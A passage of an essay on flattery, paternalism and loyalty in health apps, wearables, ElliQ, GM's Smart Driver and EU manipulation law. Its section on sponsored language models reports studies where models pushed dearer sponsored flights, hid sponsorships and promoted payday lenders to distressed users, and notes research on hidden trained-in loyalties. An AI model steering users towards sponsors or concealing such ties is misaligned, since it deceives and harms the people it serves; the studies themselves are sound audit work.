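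Sarah Conly, an American philosopher, thinks nudges are too weak. In *Against Autonomy* (2012), she argues that people so often undermine their own goals that governments should sometimes stop them, for instance by banning cigarettes. She wants coercion to serve people's long-term goals, to work, and to do more good than harm. An open ban also avoids the manipulation that critics see in nudges. But her argument gives little support to a company that flatters its customers, because it relies on public decisions about harms and benefits rather than on trust in the device's seller.

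### Sleep-apnoea machines

People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing properly at night. A continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP) machine keeps their airways open by blowing air through a mask, which many people find uncomfortable. ProPublica reported in 2018 that about a third of patients didn't use their machines as directed.

It also told the story of Tony Schmidt, a 59-year-old IT specialist in Texas who registered a new machine with its manufacturer, ResMed, and opted out of receiving further information. The next morning he received an email that began, "Congratulations! You've earned yourself a badge!" He then found out that his sleep data were going to his equipment supplier and health insurer as well as his doctor. Schmidt valued the treatment, which he said had saved his career, but he returned the machine and went back to a model that stored its data on a removable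 card.

Resmed still includes praise in its product. It now offers an app called myAir with a nightly score out of 100, "milestone celebrations and encouraging messages", and an AI coach named Dawn. Resmed defines coaching in a footnote as "personalized feedback to encourage continuation of therapy". This suits most patients, but someone whose treatment isn't working may need encouragement to go back to the doctor instead.

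Resmed calculates the score from hours of use, the mask's seal, breathing interruptions and how often the mask comes off, but says it shows how well a person slept. Someone who lies awake for seven hours in a well-fitted mask could therefore score highly. The praise may depend much more on how well people use the machine than on how well they sleep.

In October 2025, Resmed added streaks, which should motivate people to use the machine for at least four hours every night, according to its *myAir app updates*. A "streak freeze" lets them miss a night. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people, also uses a four-hour threshold to decide whether to keep paying. Under CGS Medicare's *Positive Airway Pressure (PAP)* (2013), guidance that the contractor last reviewed in December 2025, payment is conditional for the first three months. For payment to continue,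 a clinician must confirm that the patient is benefiting, and the machine's data must show at least four hours of use on 70% of nights over 30 consecutive days.

That means 21 nights out of 30. A patient who wears the mask for four hours on 21 nights and not at all on the other nine passes with 84 hours of treatment, while one who wears it for three and a half hours every night fails with 105. Medicare lets patients who fail try again any number of times. State programmes and many private insurers apply similar rules. North Dakota Health and Human Services' *Continuous Positive Airway Device (CPAP)* (2026), for example, requires the same four hours on 70% of nights.

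Medicare's CPAP rule can cut off people who would have benefited. The Hospitalist's *CMS CPAP Rule Could Deny Coverage for Some Who Benefit Long Term* describes a study of 132,492 patients of Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, which doesn't withdraw machines over low early use. Only 49% would have met Medicare's standard in the first 90 days. Among the rest, 36% were still using their machines at one year, although the researchers counted any use. About 21% averaged at least two hours a night, which has some benefit according to specialists' guidelines. Patients who would have failed the standard were more likely to be poorer, female or non-white, and their apnoea was less severe on average.

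Insurers reasonably worry about paying for machines that patients don't use. Their trade association told ProPublica that a cheaper treatment might suit those patients. But saving money is a different motive from helping the patient, so the rule is mostly not paternalistic. It also doesn't fit Conly's defence of coercion very well. The threat of losing the machine may push some people to persist, but those who fail lose a treatment that might have helped them. Eric Umansky, an editor at ProPublica, was using his machine for only about three hours because he needed a new mask. His supplier warned him that the insurer might not pay for the mask because he wasn't using the machine enough.

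"You're on a seven-day streak!" is cheerful feedback for someone who owns the machine outright and shares the data with nobody, but it also gives patients in their first three months of Medicare coverage a rough idea of whether the payments will continue. The app would be more useful to these patients if it mentioned the coverage rule alongside the streak.

The evidence that myAir improves use is weaker than the marketing suggests. Resmed's *myAir™ patient support software and app*, a page for clinicians, promotes badges as a way to "encourage ongoing use" and claims 17% better compliance when patients use myAir alongside the company's monitoring software. The patient page cites a retrospective analysis from 2018, which used existing records rather than assigning patients to the app at random. If the 17% comes from this kind of comparison, some of it may be because keen patients are more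 likely to sign up. The app also combines praise with scores, instructions and troubleshooting, so even a reliable figure for the whole app wouldn't show how much the badges contributed.

### Vitality's discounted watch

Vitality, the health programme run by Discovery, lets members get an Apple Watch for a small initial fee and reduce their later payments by exercising. In 2018, a British member paid £29 upfront, then up to £12.50 a month for two years. The monthly payment fell to zero for anyone who earned 160 activity points, which took 20 days of 12,500 steps. An inactive member paid £329 in total, the same as the shop price.

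Hafner, Pollard and van Stolk (2018) evaluated the offer in *Incentives and physical activity*, a study that Discovery commissioned from the research organisation RAND Europe. They analysed data on 422,643 Vitality members in Britain, the United States and South Africa, of whom 91,000 had taken the watch. All of them could already earn weekly rewards for exercise. They compared each person's recorded activity before and after taking the watch, and used members without it to adjust for seasonal and other trends.

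On average, members recorded 34% more active days after taking the watch, or 4.8 extra days a month. The watch might simply have recorded exercise that their old phones and pedometers missed, so the researchers repeated the analysis with people who had logged at least one heart-rate workout beforehand and therefore probably owned a good tracker already. Converting their published estimates into percentages gives these increases in active days:

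| | Britain | United States | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 27.7% | 30.6% | 44.2% |
| Members who had already logged heart rate | 11.2% | 26.5% | 13.8% |

Hafner and colleagues expected smaller percentages in the second group because its members were already more active. In Britain, however, that group had recorded 13.5 active days a month before taking the watch, hardly more than the 13.2 for everyone who took it. Much of the British increase may therefore have come from better recording, or from people getting their first proper tracker. Some of the change was real exercise, though, because gym-verified visits rose by 8% to 10.5% among members who had used a gym before.

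Comparing people with themselves removes lasting differences, such as some members being sportier than others, but it can't fully remove changes that coincide with the purchase. Someone who decides in January to get fit may order the watch because of that decision, and would have exercised more anyway. The researchers checked for rising activity in the two months before people took the watch, but this could miss a sudden resolution. They also excluded anyone who had left Vitality. Obese, inactive British members recorded 160% more active days with the watch, but only 6% of that group took it, and those who did may have been unusually determined.

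A follow-up by Romanelli, Parkinson and colleagues (2023), *The Vitality Active Rewards with Apple Watch Benefit*, used British data up to September 2022. Active days rose 40% with a member's first watch, and the increase seemed to last after the deal ended, but they rose only 13% with the second watch and 11% with the third. This study was also observational, and neither study varied the watch's messages, so they can't show whether praise contributed.

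Members who sign up for the watch themselves have consented, so the scheme isn't paternalistic towards them. It gives them a way to counter their own present bias, because an inactive month soon costs them money, while the health benefits of exercise come much later.

### AI coaches in wearables

The newer AI coaches rely more on conversation. Google began offering its Health Coach worldwide in May 2026 and describes it as "designed to adapt to your personal health goals". On its shop page, Google promises coaching "to bring out your best". Apple's Workout Buddy congratulates runners aloud. Apple is also testing an app in which people discuss their symptoms and conditions with an AI. Rogerson (2026), in *Apple launches private AI health study app*, reports that the test opened to 200,000 people in November.

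AI health coaches mostly avoid criticism as paternalistic because users choose their own goals. The criticism is stronger if a coach adds its own goals. A woman who asks for help training for a 10-kilometre run has agreed to reminders about training, but not to congratulations on losing weight. If she has had an eating disorder, such praise could also harm her, even if the coach's designers meant it kindly.

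Vitality has published some results for its AI system, which runs on Gemini and recommends health actions to members. *Vitality AI targets rising employer costs with health data* (Randall, 2026) reports that 54% of the 210,000 people who received a recommendation completed at least one. Members who got personalised recommendations were 1.4 times as likely to have a bowel cancer screening. In a walking programme, average daily steps rose from about 4,900 to 6,900, but this figure covers only around 1,500 people who took part for at least five weeks, so it leaves out anyone who gave up sooner. People also often join a walking programme when they are at their least active, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. As with Discovery's driving coach, a randomised trial would be more convincing than any of these numbers.

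### ElliQ and loneliness

ElliQ is a small tabletop robot that the Israeli company Intuition Robotics makes for older people. It starts conversations on its own. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023) describes reminders to take medicine and drink water, followed by a virtual trip abroad for coffee. A user in Maryland told AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* that the robot asks about her day and remembers her cat's name. Much of its encouragement therefore consists of showing interest in the user rather than giving compliments.

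AARP gives the price of ElliQ as $60 a month plus a $250 enrolment fee, but public agencies in several states supply the robot free. New York's Office for the Aging had placed about 750 of its 900 units by March 2026, according to Hoodline (2026). Active users there interact with ElliQ about 37 times a day for 23 minutes in total, an average of less than 40 seconds per interaction.

The agency's reported 95% reduction in loneliness is based on users' own accounts, and ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) describes the pilot's wellbeing data as unpublished. Small (2026), in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’*, says the 95% applies to people who used the robot for at least 30 days. Suppose 100 people receive a robot, 40 stop using it within a month without feeling any better, and 57 of the remaining 60 say they are less lonely. The success rate is then 95% among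 those who kept using it, but 57% among everyone who received one. It is also unclear whether 95% of users felt somewhat less lonely or loneliness itself fell by 95%, which would be a much stronger claim.

Individual stories suggest that the robot helps some people a great deal. A widow in New York told Fortune (2023) that she wondered whether she could have got through months of grief without ElliQ. When she fell, it heard her and phoned a neighbour. But grief often eases with time, so only a comparison with people still waiting for a robot could show how much ElliQ helps on average.

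### When somebody else buys the device

Dworkin's second condition is much easier to meet when one person buys a device for another, because the buyer usually cannot consent to what the device does to another adult. How much this matters depends on who the user is. Dworkin cites John Stuart Mill's view that the burden of proof falls on those who object to interfering with a child, but on those who interfere with an adult of sound mind.

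Parents can choose a toothbrush that flatters a four-year-old, at least if the aim is clean teeth. They have less authority over a 15-year-old's watch. A teenager can understand why sleep matters, and may reasonably object to a device that praises her for going to bed early and tells her parents when she stays up late.

Suppose a son buys his 80-year-old mother an ElliQ robot. Dworkin describes a similar case in which a father doubts that one of his children can manage an inheritance, so he leaves the money to a sibling to spend on that child's behalf. The child had no right to the money, so it is doubtful whether the father has interfered with anyone's liberty. Similarly, the mother loses nothing by receiving the robot, and she is free to unplug it. But if the son makes the robot a condition of her staying in her own home, or receives an alert whenever she skips a tablet, he puts pressure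 on her. His motives may also be mixed, because the alerts let him worry less.

With a health plan or an employer, the third condition is the most likely to fail. Adrian Gore, Discovery's chief executive, told TechCentral, "When our members thrive, we're more profitable." Randall reports that Vitality promotes its AI to American employers with figures showing 4% lower claims costs among engaged clients and a 180% return on investment. The interests do overlap, as Gore says, but only partly. Suppose a screening test costs an employer $1,000 today and saves $5,000 in treatment eight years later. If most employees leave within four years, the employer loses money on a test that is good for them. An employer that cared only about its own claims would want the coach to praise whatever pays off sooner.

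Employees can ignore a watch's compliments, but they may not feel free to decline the watch if managers can see who enrolled or if declining costs money. An employer could reduce this problem by paying for the device without receiving data about individuals, and by letting each employee choose the goals and switch off the praise.

### Praise that talks down

Some adults find constant praise insulting. A badge for sleeping through the night resembles a sticker from a primary-school teacher, and praise for an easy task can imply that the speaker expected failure. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that paternalism treats adults as less able than they are to run their own lives. On this view, a device can be condescending without interfering with anything. This helps explain why people call many devices paternalistic that don't meet Dworkin's conditions. The complaint that Alberts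 and colleagues call mothering is of this kind.

The task that a health device praises may not be easy. If a third of patients struggle with a CPAP machine, completing the first night is an achievement, and nobody else may congratulate a patient who lives alone. Several ElliQ users say that the robot's attention helps them. Praise from Ida, the exercise speaker, also pleased more participants than it annoyed, especially among beginners. Removing all praise to spare the people it annoys would take away something that many others value.

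Since people differ so much, it makes sense to let them choose. One ElliQ owner told Fortune (2026) that he sometimes has to tell the robot to leave him alone for a while, but he appreciates that it remembers details about him. A health app could ask new patients whether they want congratulations, plain figures or only warnings, and ask again after a few months, when they have more experience. Turning off the praise should leave the medical information in place. The app should also respect the patient's answer. In Schmidt's case, the company sent him a badge the morning after he had opted out.

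## Whose objectives a device serves

A patient who can choose between congratulations and plain figures has some control over how her device speaks, but she may still not know whose goals it serves. A household device often has several principals, the parties on whose behalf it acts. Dana's car acts for Dana when it plans her route, for Sam when Sam is driving, for the carmaker when it offers a subscription and for the insurer when it records hard braking.

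A loyal device puts its user's interests first when they conflict with those of whoever built or funds it. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar definition and adds that designers should remove conflicts of interest where they can and make the rest obvious to users. A loyal car may still help the insurer, for instance by advising Dana to brake gently, as long as it wouldn't sacrifice her interests to do so.

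### A choice between three messages

Suppose Dana's insurance is due for renewal and the car can give her one message this evening. The benefits are invented:

| Message | Benefit to Dana | Benefit to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| "Another insurer would charge you less for the same cover." | 10 | 0 |
| "Leave a longer gap and you'll brake hard less often." | 6 | 6 |
| "You're one of our best drivers, Dana. Shall I renew your policy?" | −1 | 9 |

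The last message costs Dana a little because she would probably stop looking for a better price. The car scores each message with a weight, w, that runs from 0 (only Dana counts) to 1 (only the insurer counts):

score = (1 − w) × benefit to Dana + w × benefit to the insurer

The message about the cheaper insurer scores 10 − 10w, the braking advice always scores 6, and the flattering offer scores 10w − 1. The car therefore mentions the cheaper insurer if w is below 0.4, gives the braking advice if w is between 0.4 and 0.7, and makes Dana the flattering renewal offer if w is above 0.7.

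A car with a w of 0.5 would leave out the message that would help its driver most. It would still seem loyal, because its braking advice is sound, it doesn't flatter her, and she wouldn't notice the absence of a message she has never heard.

Suppose the road will be icy tomorrow. A warning is worth 8 to Dana and 8 to the insurer, and every other message is worth less to both. The car gives the warning whatever w is, even if it serves only the insurer. So a thousand accurate ice warnings, though good evidence that the car can detect ice, don't show whose interests it puts first. Only a choice where those interests conflict can show that, and a single choice only narrows w to a range. If Dana hears the braking advice at renewal time, w is between 0.4 and 0.7, assuming that she has judged the benefits correctly and that the car knew about the cheaper policy.

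*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an advertising system that works much like this. In it, restaurants in a food court pay to influence a language model's recommendations. The platform tries to maximise the advertisers' value plus the user's satisfaction, which corresponds to a w of 0.5. Counting satisfaction discourages pushy wording, which annoys people. But satisfaction isn't the same as benefit, and a compliment that left Dana happy with an overpriced policy would still count as a gain.

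### Language models with a sponsor

A company whose assistant runs on a language model can instruct the model to favour a sponsor, without setting a numerical weight for it. Several researchers have measured how far models comply.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The system instructions encouraged, but did not require, each model to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. The model could recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's bias towards particular brands wouldn't distort the results. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

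In another experiment, the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but the models often failed to mention the sponsorship. These are averages for four of the models:

| | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when suggesting an alternative |
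|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Grok favoured sponsors most often but was also the most open about them, while Claude favoured them less often and was less open. A device that passes a loyalty test based on one of these behaviours could therefore fail a test based on the other.

The figures for hidden sponsorship are less reliable, because Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the replies. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. When three models judged the same 1,000 replies for hidden sponsorship, the rates ranged from 5% to 34%. With GPT-4o as the judge, the open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53%.

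Both studies found that models favour sponsors more when the user seems rich. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, models favoured sponsors at an average rate of 64% for users whose details suggested privilege and 49% for those whose details suggested disadvantage. Maier and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the airline's commission separately for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, but raising the commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed them. The model seems to have followed the request to favour sponsors unless the user plainly couldn't afford it, rather than weighing the company's profit against the user's loss as the car in the invented example does. A small commission might then produce as much bias as a large one. In a car, the vehicle itself also gives the assistant a strong clue to the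 driver's wealth.

Telling a model to serve the customer doesn't reliably help. Maier and colleagues found that an instruction to consider only the customer's interests reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. But when Wu and colleagues tried a similar instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended sponsored flights more often than before, in many cases over 90% of the time.

Users had more success. Maier and colleagues added a request for a neutral table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI models. The paper's title credits the table, but asking for the cheapest flight may account for most of the drop, since that request alone cut the open models' rate to 2.4%. Either request wouldn't help much in a car, because Dana can't read a table while driving and may not think to ask for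 alternatives when the car suggests a café unprompted.

The most worrying result concerned users in financial distress. Maier and colleagues told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. The two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials and the open models in 958 of 1,000. The researchers detected promotion by keyword, so a warning against such loans would also have counted, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this was rare.

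Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, the flights were imaginary, and neither study tested a household device or measured compliments. Still, Sabour and colleagues found that people often follow an assistant with a hidden goal, so a sponsor that can influence the model can probably influence the user. Good general performance doesn't show that a model is free of such influence. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructions to insert adverts lowered models' scores by only about 2% on some standard tests.

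### General Motors' Smart Driver

A device can also give its user honest feedback while its maker sells the data to someone whose interests conflict with the user's. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, accused General Motors of doing this, in the agency's first action over data from connected cars. The case concerned Smart Driver, a feature of GM's OnStar service that gave drivers badges, "streaks" and feedback on habits such as hard braking.

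The FTC's *Complaint*, issued in final form in January 2026, describes how people enrolled at the dealership. One screen offered Smart Driver together with alerts about tyre pressure, oil changes and theft. It had a single button for accepting both, and nobody could get the alerts without Smart Driver. The summary that followed listed the alerts but left out Smart Driver, and GM told dealers to describe Smart Driver as one of several notifications for looking after the car.

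GM told drivers it collected the data to inform them about their own driving. According to the FTC, it also sold the data to Verisk and LexisNexis, which compile reports on consumers for insurers. The reports typically covered six months and included events such as hard braking and driving at over 80 miles per hour. Many drivers discovered them only after an insurer had refused or cancelled their cover or raised their premium. One customer complained to GM, "now you're making me pay more to my insurance company." WSB-TV, an American television station, reported on another driver, who found that GM had shared 603 entries about her.

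The FTC also alleged that GM collected precise locations every three seconds, eventually from about nine million vehicles. Other companies could license this data for purposes such as planning roads and analysing outdoor advertising.

Drivers' interests conflicted with GM's over what happened to the driving data Smart Driver recorded, and an audit of its messages alone would have missed that conflict. The badges might not count as flattery by any test. If GM awarded them only for good driving, the praise was closely tied to behaviour, and feedback about hard braking could have made people safer.

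The case is weaker evidence that badges lure people into sharing data. The FTC alleged that GM presented Smart Driver as a game-like tool, but also that many drivers didn't know they had enrolled. Badges can't have persuaded those drivers to sign up. The FTC didn't say in its complaint how many premiums rose, or whether any careful drivers paid less. Because GM settled, no court tested the allegations.

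The FTC approved the final order 2–0. For five years, GM may not give location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies such as LexisNexis. For 20 years, it must get drivers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing such data, with some exceptions for emergencies. It must also let all American customers request a copy of their data, ask for its deletion and opt out of most collection. In letters to people who commented on the order, the FTC (2026) added that GM needs separate consent for each unrelated feature and must keep a public list of the companies that receive the data.

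Two trade associations, one for insurers and one for data companies, asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban. The insurers argued that it would harm consumers, limit competition and burden smaller companies. The FTC replied that drivers who want a discount can still send their data directly to their insurer through a phone app or a device in the car. Drivers who knowingly choose to share their data can therefore still benefit, though it takes them more effort than having the carmaker supply it.

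GM stopped supplying data to Verisk and LexisNexis in March 2024 and closed Smart Driver that June, before the FTC announced its case. After the final order, GM told CyberInsider that it "remains committed to protecting customer privacy" and to making sure customers understand its practices. In October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle similar allegations by 36 state attorneys general. Oregon's attorney general said, "People bought a car, not a tracking device" (Constantin, 2026, *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data*). *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data* (Walford, 2026) also counts $12.75 million from an earlier agreement with California.

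### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

The FTC's order against GM relies mainly on consent. After five years, GM can again share drivers' data with consumer reporting agencies if the drivers agree. Some scholars want the law to go further and require companies to act in their users' interests.

The best-known proposal comes from Yale law professor Jack Balkin. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or doctor, has a legal duty to put another person's interests first. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2016) developed the idea of an information fiduciary, who has special duties because of a relationship with the person whose information they hold. He would apply it to digital companies that collect and use people's data because, according to an abstract reproduced in *Fiduciaries* (2020), people depend on these companies and are vulnerable to them. The legal scholars Neil Richards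 and Woodrow Hartzog have also argued for a duty of loyalty in privacy law.

Aguirre and colleagues focus on how companies design AI assistants and make money from them. They suggest that an AI system could be more loyal than a doctor or lawyer because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect, though the company that built it still has interests of its own. They want revenue to depend on whether people use the assistant rather than on what it does, for example by including the assistant in the price of the device or charging a subscription.

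This would remove the coffee chain's payment for sending Dana past its door, but a company that depends on renewals would still have a motive to flatter her. Subscriptions are already a large business for carmakers. Aguirre and colleagues also worry that only richer people might be able to afford loyal assistants.

Supporters of loyalty also disagree about what counts as the user's interest. Aguirre and colleagues would ideally have the assistant learn its user's values from the user's choices. Greenwood's *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes an assistant that helps a man choose a dishwasher and gives priority to his stated interests. Suppose Dana asks her car for honest feedback but keeps renewing the subscription because she enjoys its compliments. Her choices favour the flattery that her request rules out. Her best interest may depend on whether the compliments make her careless.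 A car that learned only from her choices could flatter her more and still count as loyal.

A device that is loyal to one person can harm others. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has promised to have dinner with both his wife and a visiting secretary-general, so his assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre's group replies that a truly loyal assistant would share its user's consideration for other people, and that designers should also set some hard limits. These limits matter because some users have little consideration for others. In a car, the limits would have to protect Sam and everyone else on the road.

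*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal for AI agents that carry out tasks for people. The duty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy the agent, because software isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages. These companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and avoid materially harming users by steering them towards the companies' own products or partners. They would need informed consent to use data for anything beyond the user's instructions, and further consent before certain high-stakes actions.

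Disclosure alone isn't enough, they argue, because users often can't see which options an agent rejected, as when Dana's car doesn't mention the cheaper insurer. But the duty would apply only when an agent acts with authority that the user has delegated, starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance. It might cover a car that chooses a garage and books a repair, but probably not one that compliments Dana and suggests a café, even though a commission could bias both.

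In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen, then both at Columbia Law School, published a critique of Balkin's idea. They introduce the critique in *Symposium*. They doubt that fiduciary duties can deal with companies whose power comes from their market share and constant surveillance. They also fear the idea will make people complacent and distract them from stronger regulation.

Their objection is most convincing for devices that depend on adverts. A doctor may occasionally have a conflict of interest, but a doctor's job is still to treat patients. A company that sells adverts on a speaker has a conflict whenever somebody asks the speaker what to buy, so full loyalty would cost it much of that income. Aguirre and colleagues partly agree, since they think loyal AI requires a different business model. The objection is weaker when people pay the full cost of a device upfront, because its maker can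 be loyal without giving up much. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that in healthcare and finance, duties to patients and clients already coexist with companies' duties to shareholders, and sometimes override them.

### What an outsider can check

Owners, journalists and consumer groups can investigate much of this without waiting for a new law. Some answers, however, require the system instructions, the company's logs or its contracts:

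| Question | What an outsider can check | What needs inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target behaviour? | Whether users can see and change the goal | System instructions, which may contain other goals |
| Who pays? | Prices, subscriptions and announced partnerships | Contracts that set commissions |
| Where do the data go? | Privacy notices, copies of one's own data and reports from data brokers | Logs of data transfers |
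| Can users switch off the praise and keep the functions? | The settings, by trying them | Nothing |
| What does the device say when the user's interest and the sponsor's diverge? | Answers to repeated test questions | Logs of unprompted suggestions, and system instructions |

Asking who receives a device's data would have exposed GM's Smart Driver, whose users could find their driving events in LexisNexis reports. GM's public list of recipients should now make that question easier for its customers to answer. The off-switch test needs the least expertise. Samsung's fridge adverts originally failed a version of it, because owners who turned them off also lost the weather forecast.

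Testing what a device says takes more work, since the tester has to create a conflict between the user's interests and the sponsor's. Suppose a consumer group knows that a coffee chain sponsors a car's assistant. It asks for a coffee stop 100 times when the sponsor's café is the cheapest and nearest, and the assistant recommends that café 95 times. This isn't evidence of favouritism, because an assistant that served the driver would do the same. The group then asks 100 times when the sponsor's café is more expensive and further away, and the assistant recommends it 60 times. If the assistant recommends a similar chain that isn't a sponsor only 5 times out of 100 under the same conditions, the difference of 55 percentage points is strong evidence of favouritism. Repeating the test before and after a sponsorship begins would help rule out other explanations, such as better coffee.

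An owner could also track for a few months whether the car's compliments tend to come just before offers. But one household's record would be small and wouldn't show whether the car treats other drivers differently. The audit of the career-reflection agent was much more informative because the researchers had every message.

Inspecting the system instructions would reveal any explicit request to favour a sponsor or to open with a compliment. But a company can change its instructions overnight, and a model's behaviour can depart far from them, as GPT-5.1's did when it was told to serve only the customer. Developers can also train a bias into a model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train openly available models to have hidden loyalties that tests based only on a model's answers fail to detect. Logs are more useful than instructions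 because they record what the device told people and what it offered next. But they also contain private details about users, so companies would have more reason to share them with an independent auditor than to publish them.

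## Legal tests for manipulative devices

An auditor's logs might show that a car compliments its drivers mainly when trying to sell them something. A regulator could act on this only if the carmaker had broken a law. Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general ban on flattery, so a complaint has to rely on rules about manipulation, unfair selling or privacy.

Two invented sales pitches can test those rules. In the first, Dana's car offers Premium with the line "A driver like you deserves Premium" but leaves out the price, which is €15 a month after the free trial. In the second, Margaret, who has dementia, has a speaker that reminds her to take her tablets. It now also tells her, "You're marvellous at looking after yourself, Margaret. Shall I order more memory vitamins?" The vitamins cost €60 a month and do nothing for her memory.

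### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its ban on harmful manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, and two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted guidelines on how it interprets the ban. Radel-Cormann notes that these are non-binding. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system only if it meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques.
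2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
3. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Dana's car might meet the first condition. The Act refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, which suggests that a company must intend to manipulate. But DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reads the guidelines as requiring only that the system deploys such techniques, whatever any human intended. On that reading, a carmaker couldn't escape the condition just by showing that its language model had picked up flattery in training. The guidelines allow "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions if it also explains the system's objectives and how it works, but Dana's car explains neither.

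For the second condition, the guidelines use a test from consumer law, which is whether a practice leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise make. In the invented trial of the Premium offer, the compliment changed about 30 decisions per 1,000 drivers. The third condition is harder to meet, because a compliment doesn't stop Dana from asking what Premium costs. Leaving out the price does more to prevent an informed decision than the compliment does.

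Most flattering nudges would probably fail the fourth condition, significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that this harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and that its significance depends on its severity, scale, cumulative effects, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. If Dana pays for two months before she cancels, she loses €30. In the trial, the compliment produced 25 extra sign-ups per 1,000 drivers that didn't last. Across a million drivers, that would be 25,000 people losing €30 each, or €750,000 in total. A regulator could argue that this scale makes the harm significant, but the argument is weak because the carmaker could easily refund each person's €30. The argument would be weaker still for a nudge that leads to an unwanted coffee stop, and a nudge towards gentler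 braking does no harm.

False praise about safety is more likely to meet the fourth condition. If years of compliments convinced a bad driver that he needn't slow down, he or someone else could die. But a complainant would have to show that the praise changed the driver's behaviour, and the experiments on machine praise so far are too small and too short to establish that.

### Exploiting age or disability

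Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* compares it with Article 5(1)(a). Both require material distortion and significant harm, but Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require a manipulative technique. Margaret's family would therefore need to prove that the speaker exploited her dementia, but not that the compliment was deceptive. According to EPR, a European network of disability services, the guidelines describe preventing the exploitation of cognitive limitations as an aim of the Act.

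Margaret's harm is also more serious than Dana's. Two years of vitamins would cost her €1,440, which is a lot on a small pension, and she may not remember that there is anything to complain about. The company could reply that its speaker gives everyone the same compliment and that it didn't know Margaret was ill. It isn't clear that a device can "exploit" a condition its maker doesn't know about. But this speaker already reminds her to take her tablets, and her repeated orders of vitamins she hasn't opened are a further clue for the company.

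The same false praise would probably be lawful if the speaker used it only to get Margaret to take her prescribed tablets, because taking them is good for her. The family could still object to it as paternalism, but the Act does not ban paternalism without harmful distortion.

### European consumer law

A complaint about a sale is more likely to succeed under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which does not require significant harm. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, describes the existing law as a general safety net. The directive applies before, during and after a sale to every kind of trader that targets consumers in the EU, including makers of cars and speakers.

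Dana's strongest point is the missing price, because leaving important information out of an offer can be a misleading omission. The compliment is harder to challenge. The directive allows ordinary advertising exaggeration and statements not meant to be taken literally, which probably covers "a driver like you deserves Premium". "You're one of the best on the road" is riskier for the carmaker, since the car has measured Dana's driving and she may think the remark is based on those measurements. The directive also covers deception about a trader's motives, so Dana could argue that the car disguised a sales pitch as feedback.

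Courts normally ask how a practice would affect an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. If a trader could foresee that the practice would particularly affect a vulnerable group, courts consider an average member of that group instead. Margaret's family would rely on this second test. Dana would have to explain why a reasonably observant driver would be swayed by a compliment.

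Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, another EU law, forbids online platforms to use dark patterns, meaning interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. An online platform is a service that stores and publishes material for its users, such as a social network or a marketplace, so the rule does not cover a fridge that suggests a water filter or a car that sells its maker's own subscription. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 25 also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or EU data-protection law already covers. Article 25 would therefore rarely help the owner of a household device.

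### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The Act was still a proposal on 1 December, when *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) discussed its rules on addictive design. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. After they agree, companies would have 12 months to comply, so the law can't apply before the end of 2027.

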